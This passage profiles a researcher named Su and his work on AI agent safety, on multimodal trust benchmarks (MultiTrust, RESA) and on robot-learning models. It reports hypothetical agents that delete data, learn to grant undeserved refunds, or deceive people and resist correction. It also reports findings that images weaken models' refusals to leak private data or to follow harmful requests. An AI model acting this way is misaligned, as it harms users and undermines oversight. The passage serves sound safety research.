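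The most direct evidence comes from the acknowledgments in Dong's thesis, where Dong writes that Su put great effort into all of Dong's doctoral work, made constructive suggestions, and helped him settle on a research direction and plan his path. The thanks are specific and cover the whole doctorate, including both attack papers, though people tend to be generous in acknowledgments and Dong also thanks Zhu for helping him find his direction. Dong calls Su 副研究员 ("associate research fellow") in the same passage, so in December 2021 Su's Chinese title was the research rank, not 副教授 ("associate professor").

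Su might also be on some papers simply because he is a senior member of the group, but there is some reason to doubt that this was routine. He is an author of only one of the five papers in Pang's slides, while Zhu is an author of all five. He also isn't an author of a 2018 paper on defense by Fangzhou Liao, Dong and others, although he wrote the momentum paper with both of them.

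## What does he work on now?

Su's recent papers are mostly about AI agents, the trustworthiness of models that take in images as well as text, and robots that learn from demonstrations. The 2025 survey of agents is the best guide to his views on safety, because he is its first author and, with Jun Zhu, a corresponding author.

### Why an agent's mistakes are worse

A chatbot that makes something up gives its user false information, but an agent can also act on what it makes up. Su and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes up a file path and then runs a command to delete what is there. The agent may also store the mistake in memory and rely on it in later tasks, where a filter on incoming requests won't catch it.

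The survey sorts agents into five levels of autonomy, based on a scheme from Google DeepMind. Level 1 agents, such as bots that answer common questions, follow fixed scripts. Siri and Alexa are at level 2. Level 3 agents, such as AutoGPT, plan their own steps and use tools, and level 4 agents also review their past behavior and change their strategy. Level 5 agents would have lasting goals and human values, and the survey's example is the fictional Samantha from the film *Her*.

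| New ability | First appears at | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Level 3 | False information lasts and affects later decisions | An agent wrongly remembers that a risky tool worked, and uses it again |
| Planning in several steps | Level 3 | Small early errors grow | A coding agent misjudges how parts of a program depend on one another, then rewrites and deploys it |
| Tools | Level 3 | Some effects are impossible to undo | An agent that is supposed to free disk space deletes the system's whole log directory |
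| Reflection | Level 4 | The agent teaches itself bad habits | A customer service agent learns that refunds end arguments, and gives them to people who shouldn't get them |
| Talking to other agents | Level 5 | Errors spread | One agent raises a false alarm, and the others move work around until the system becomes unstable |

The survey doesn't clearly separate levels 4 and 5. Its table puts coordination between agents at level 5, but its text says level 4 agents already coordinate.

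Su and colleagues also rate the risk to eight parts of a system. They rate the risk as "high" for agents in all eight, but for language models on their own only in planning and reasoning. These ratings are judgments based on other people's research, not measured failure rates.

The introduction also discusses risks beyond software security. Su and colleagues write that AI may eventually reason better than people in nearly every field, and that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. Even an agent with a harmless goal could therefore conflict with people, and it might deceive them or resist correction. Most of these ideas come from earlier writers, so the passage is better evidence of the seven authors' shared concerns than of a new argument.

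### An agent that weighs its own risks

The survey covers defenses at five points: input, memory, planning, action and feedback. Su and colleagues find gaps in all of them. Few agents check whether an old memory is still true. Planners that take risk into account can fail when their surroundings change. Many agents have no sandbox (an isolated place to run commands safely) and no reliable way to undo their actions. More broadly, most defenses protect only one part of the agent, but an error can pass from memory to planning to action.

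Their proposal is the Reflective Risk-Aware Agent Architecture, or R2A2. In this design, a language model suggests actions, another component predicts their consequences and estimates the benefits and risks, and a filter blocks unsafe plans. The agent later reviews its decisions, and people provide instructions and feedback. Formally, the agent should

maximize E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], keeping E[Σ γᵗCₖ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₖ for every k

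Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and R is the reward for doing the task. Cₖ is the cost of one kind of harm, such as leaking private data, and dₖ is the limit on that cost. E is the expected value, and γ makes later steps count for less. This is a constrained Markov decision process, an established model that keeps harm separate from reward instead of combining them in one score.

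To choose an action, R2A2 puts a price on risk. With one kind of risk, it picks the action with the highest value of

r + λ(d − c)

where r and c are the estimated reward and cost, d is the limit and λ is the price. It then adjusts the price, with η setting the speed:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(c − d))

Suppose an agent clears disk space every day, and treat each day separately. Deleting all the logs has a reward of 10 and a cost of 6. Deleting only old ones has a reward of 7 and a cost of 1. The limit is 2, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0. On the first day the agent deletes everything, because 10 is more than 7. λ then rises to 2, the scores become 2 and 9, and on the second day the agent deletes only old logs. But each safe day lowers λ by 0.5, so on the fifth day the scores are 8 and 7.5 and the agent deletes everything again.

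In the long run, the average cost in this example is exactly 2, so the agent stays within its limit even though it wipes the logs every fifth day. An average limit makes sense for harms that add up gradually, such as overspending. R2A2's filter would have to stop the irreversible ones, but the survey gives no formula for the filter. Su and colleagues write that the method offers "quantitative safety guarantees" under standard conditions, but those guarantees concern expected costs and depend on the accuracy of the agent's estimates.

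Reflection is another weak point because, according to the survey, an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a false memory. The survey recommends limits on self-modification and an outside veto, but the equations for R2A2 include neither. R2A2 is also only a design so far, and the survey includes no experiments with it.

### Can an image make a model less trustworthy?

Su has also worked on experiments that measure how models behave. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for multimodal large language models, which take in images or video as well as text. Su is a co-author, and Yinpeng Dong and Zhu are the corresponding authors. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added nine models and a study of possible fixes.

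The newer version, MultiTrust-X, has 32 tasks and covers 30 models, seven of them proprietary. It measures truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Each of these has two parts, and the overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of all ten.

Some tasks test whether a picture changes how a model handles a question that needs only text. In one, the conversation contains private information, such as people's passwords, and someone then asks for it. The table shows how often three models refused.

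| Model | Text only | With an unrelated image | With a related image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38.0% | 27.9% | 13.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 (LLaMA-2 version) | 100.0% | 66.8% | 24.0% |

Even an unrelated image made all three models more likely to reveal the information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a language model to handle images can weaken its earlier safety training. For instance, two models built on LLaMA-2 refused 79.5% and 14.5% of harmful requests written inside images. The two models also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

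More capable models tended to get higher trust scores, but the correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in those scores unexplained. All 30 models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rankings are of little use for judging current ones.

### Does reasoning make a model safer?

Zhang and colleagues tested eight existing fixes on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, and none helped with everything. One method for reducing made-up answers improved basic perception but made the model easier to mislead. Training on refusals with the VLGuard dataset made the model much safer but less accurate on ordinary questions.

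Their own method, RESA, starts with the 2,000 safety examples in VLGuard. The team had GPT-4o write a chain of reasoning about the risks in each example and placed it before the original answer. They then trained LLaVA on the result. For a version called RESA-R, they also replaced the part of the model that processes images with one trained to withstand adversarial examples.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Overall | Truthfulness without misleading input | Robustness to attacks |
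|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.45 | 54.06 | 28.45 |
| VLGuard | 67.40 | 47.95 | 34.44 |
| RESA, safety examples only | 65.25 | 44.69 | 33.81 |
| RESA, with 10,000 general examples | 66.29 | 54.45 | 36.14 |
| RESA-R, safety examples only | 69.66 | 41.73 | 76.04 |

RESA-R has the best overall score of any open model in the study, about three points below Claude 3 Sonnet. Its lead comes mainly from a new image component rather than from reasoning. Without that component, RESA scores lower than VLGuard. The component adds 4.4 points to the average, 4.2 of them from robustness to attacks. A fairer test of reasoning would add the same component to VLGuard. RESA-R is also much less truthful than the original model.

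A smaller comparison gives better evidence for reasoning. The team trained two models on the same safety examples, one with the reasoning included and one without. Both refused nearly all harmful requests. The model trained with reasoning scored 70.0 on basic understanding and 55.0 on harder questions, against 66.1 and 50.8 for the other. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce the loss of ability from safety training, although the original model still scored higher on the harder questions, at 61.3. Adding general examples also helps, and that version of RESA is as truthful as the original model when nothing misleads it.

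Su has continued to work on this subject. He wrote "Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention" with Yichi Zhang, Dong, Zhu and others, and ML Anthology lists it as an ICLR 2026 paper. He was also the last author of a February 2026 preprint on how reasoning develops inside language models.

### A standard for generative models

As part of his work on safety, Su also chairs the working group for IEEE P7018. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, authorized the project on June 29, 2023. The planned standard would cover security risks and privacy leaks in the development, deployment and use of generative pretrained models. It would also set requirements for transparency, interpretability and explainability, and ways to measure them. The MultiTrust benchmark doesn't score any of those three properties, so it couldn't serve as a complete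 test for the standard.

IEEE standards are voluntary, but a company that claims to comply with one has to meet the requirements it marks as mandatory. A customer can also write a standard into a contract, and a government can refer to it in a law. How much P7018 matters will depend on these decisions and on how precise its requirements are. For example, a rule to publish the results of a specific test is much easier to check than a general rule to be transparent.

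IEEE gives the project's status as "Active PAR", meaning that the authorization to write the standard is in force. This doesn't show how far the draft has got. The committee responsible for P7018 has other projects on IEEE's *Active PARs* list, which has entries for October 2026. Some are still in draft, some are out for a vote, and one on testing computer vision models for vulnerabilities was due before the review committee on October 21.

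In its biography of Su, ITU cites the chairmanship as evidence of his commitment to responsible AI, but doesn't quote him. His views are known mainly from papers he co-wrote.

### Teaching a robot with two arms

Su's other main subject is robot learning. *RDT-1B* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that controls a two-armed robot using camera images and a written instruction. The first author is Songming Liu, not the Chang Liu of the image robustness study, and Su and Zhu are the corresponding authors.

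There are often several good ways to do something with two arms. Suppose half the people demonstrating a task pick up a cube with the left hand and half with the right. A model that learns the average of their movements may move both arms partway to the cube and pick up nothing.

RDT-1B avoids this with diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. The model starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement in several steps. Different random numbers can lead to different movements, so it can pick the left hand on one attempt and the right on another without mixing them. To train it, the team added noise to movements from demonstrations and had the model recover the originals by minimizing

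‖a − f(ℓ, o, √ᾱ·a + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, k)‖²

Here a is the original movement, ε is random noise, and ᾱ sets the mixture, from almost all noise near 0 to an almost clean movement near 1. The model f also receives the instruction ℓ, the observation o (mainly camera images) and the step number k. A faster sampling method cut the number of steps from 100 to five, so the robot could plan six short sequences of movements a second.

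Data was the other difficulty, since recordings from two-armed robots are scarce. Liu and colleagues combined 46 datasets from many kinds of robots, with more than a million recordings in total. They gave each physical quantity, such as the angle of a particular joint, a fixed place in a shared list, and filled in the places for any quantities a robot lacked. They then trained the model further on over 6,000 recordings from their own two-armed robot.

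The finished model folded a pair of shorts in 68% of attempts after seeing one demonstration, compared with 4% for the best of three earlier models. After five demonstrations, it passed a pen from one hand to the other and put it in a box in 40% of attempts, a task the earlier models never completed.

The evidence that diffusion itself helps is less consistent, because those tests had only eight attempts each. A version without diffusion succeeded in pouring water in an unfamiliar room four times out of eight, and the full model succeeded five times. The difference was much clearer when the instruction was to fill a cup one-third full. The full model poured the right amount all eight times, while the version without diffusion did so once.

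### Training without a robot

For *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected demonstrations without a robot. People in more than 100 homes did everyday tasks with a handheld gripper that recorded its position and camera footage. The team built about 100 of these grippers and gathered over 10,000 hours of data.

RDT2 is built on Qwen2.5-VL, an existing 7-billion-parameter model for text and images. The team first turned movements into codes so that the model could predict them the way it predicts words. Each code describes the remainder left by the previous ones, so 7.3 might become 7 and then 0.3. Next, they trained a smaller diffusion model to produce smooth movements in five steps. For fast tasks, they trained a version that needs only one step.

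They then tested RDT2 on robots, rooms, objects and instructions that weren't in its training data. It could do simple tasks such as picking up an object or wiping a table, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate "is not high". The robots' arms were new to RDT2, but each robot needed the same model of gripper and camera as the handheld device.

RDT2 did better after extra training on particular tasks. The table compares it with π0.5, a leading robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, which also got the extra training.

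| Task | RDT2 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes | 77% | 36% |
| Opening a zipper | 45% | 13% |
| Returning a table tennis ball, normal speed | 88% | 78% |
| Returning a table tennis ball, double speed | 68% | 56% |

These numbers are more reliable than those for RDT-1B because the team settled on 256 attempts per experiment. The standard error of a success rate is at most about 3 percentage points with 256 attempts, but can be as high as 18 with eight. The comparison also remains relevant because *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on a robotics competition entry, describes π0.5 as still widely used for further training in November 2026.

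Liu and colleagues also measured how training error falls as the model and the dataset grow. The part of the error that depends on data is proportional to 1/D^0.225, where D is the amount of data. Ten times as much data would cut that part by about 40%, and halving it would take about 22 times as much. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), published five months after RDT2, already used data on that scale, with more than 100,000 hours of recordings. The formula does not predict how often a robot will succeed.

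In RDT2, Liu and colleagues warn that a robot may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings, and they call for guardrails and checks before deployment. The agent survey focuses on software agents, so it doesn't address these risks. Su has worked on robot safety elsewhere, in a 2025 journal article listed on dblp. The article, "Reinforced Embodied Active Defense", is about protecting a system's vision from attacks by letting it interact with its surroundings.

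Several of Su's other robot papers from 2025 use video generation to control robots. One of them, Motus, came out in December. Many of its authors, including Zhu but not Su, later wrote "Motubrain: An Advanced World Action Model for Robot Control", an April 2026 preprint that *Z-sight* (2026) cites.
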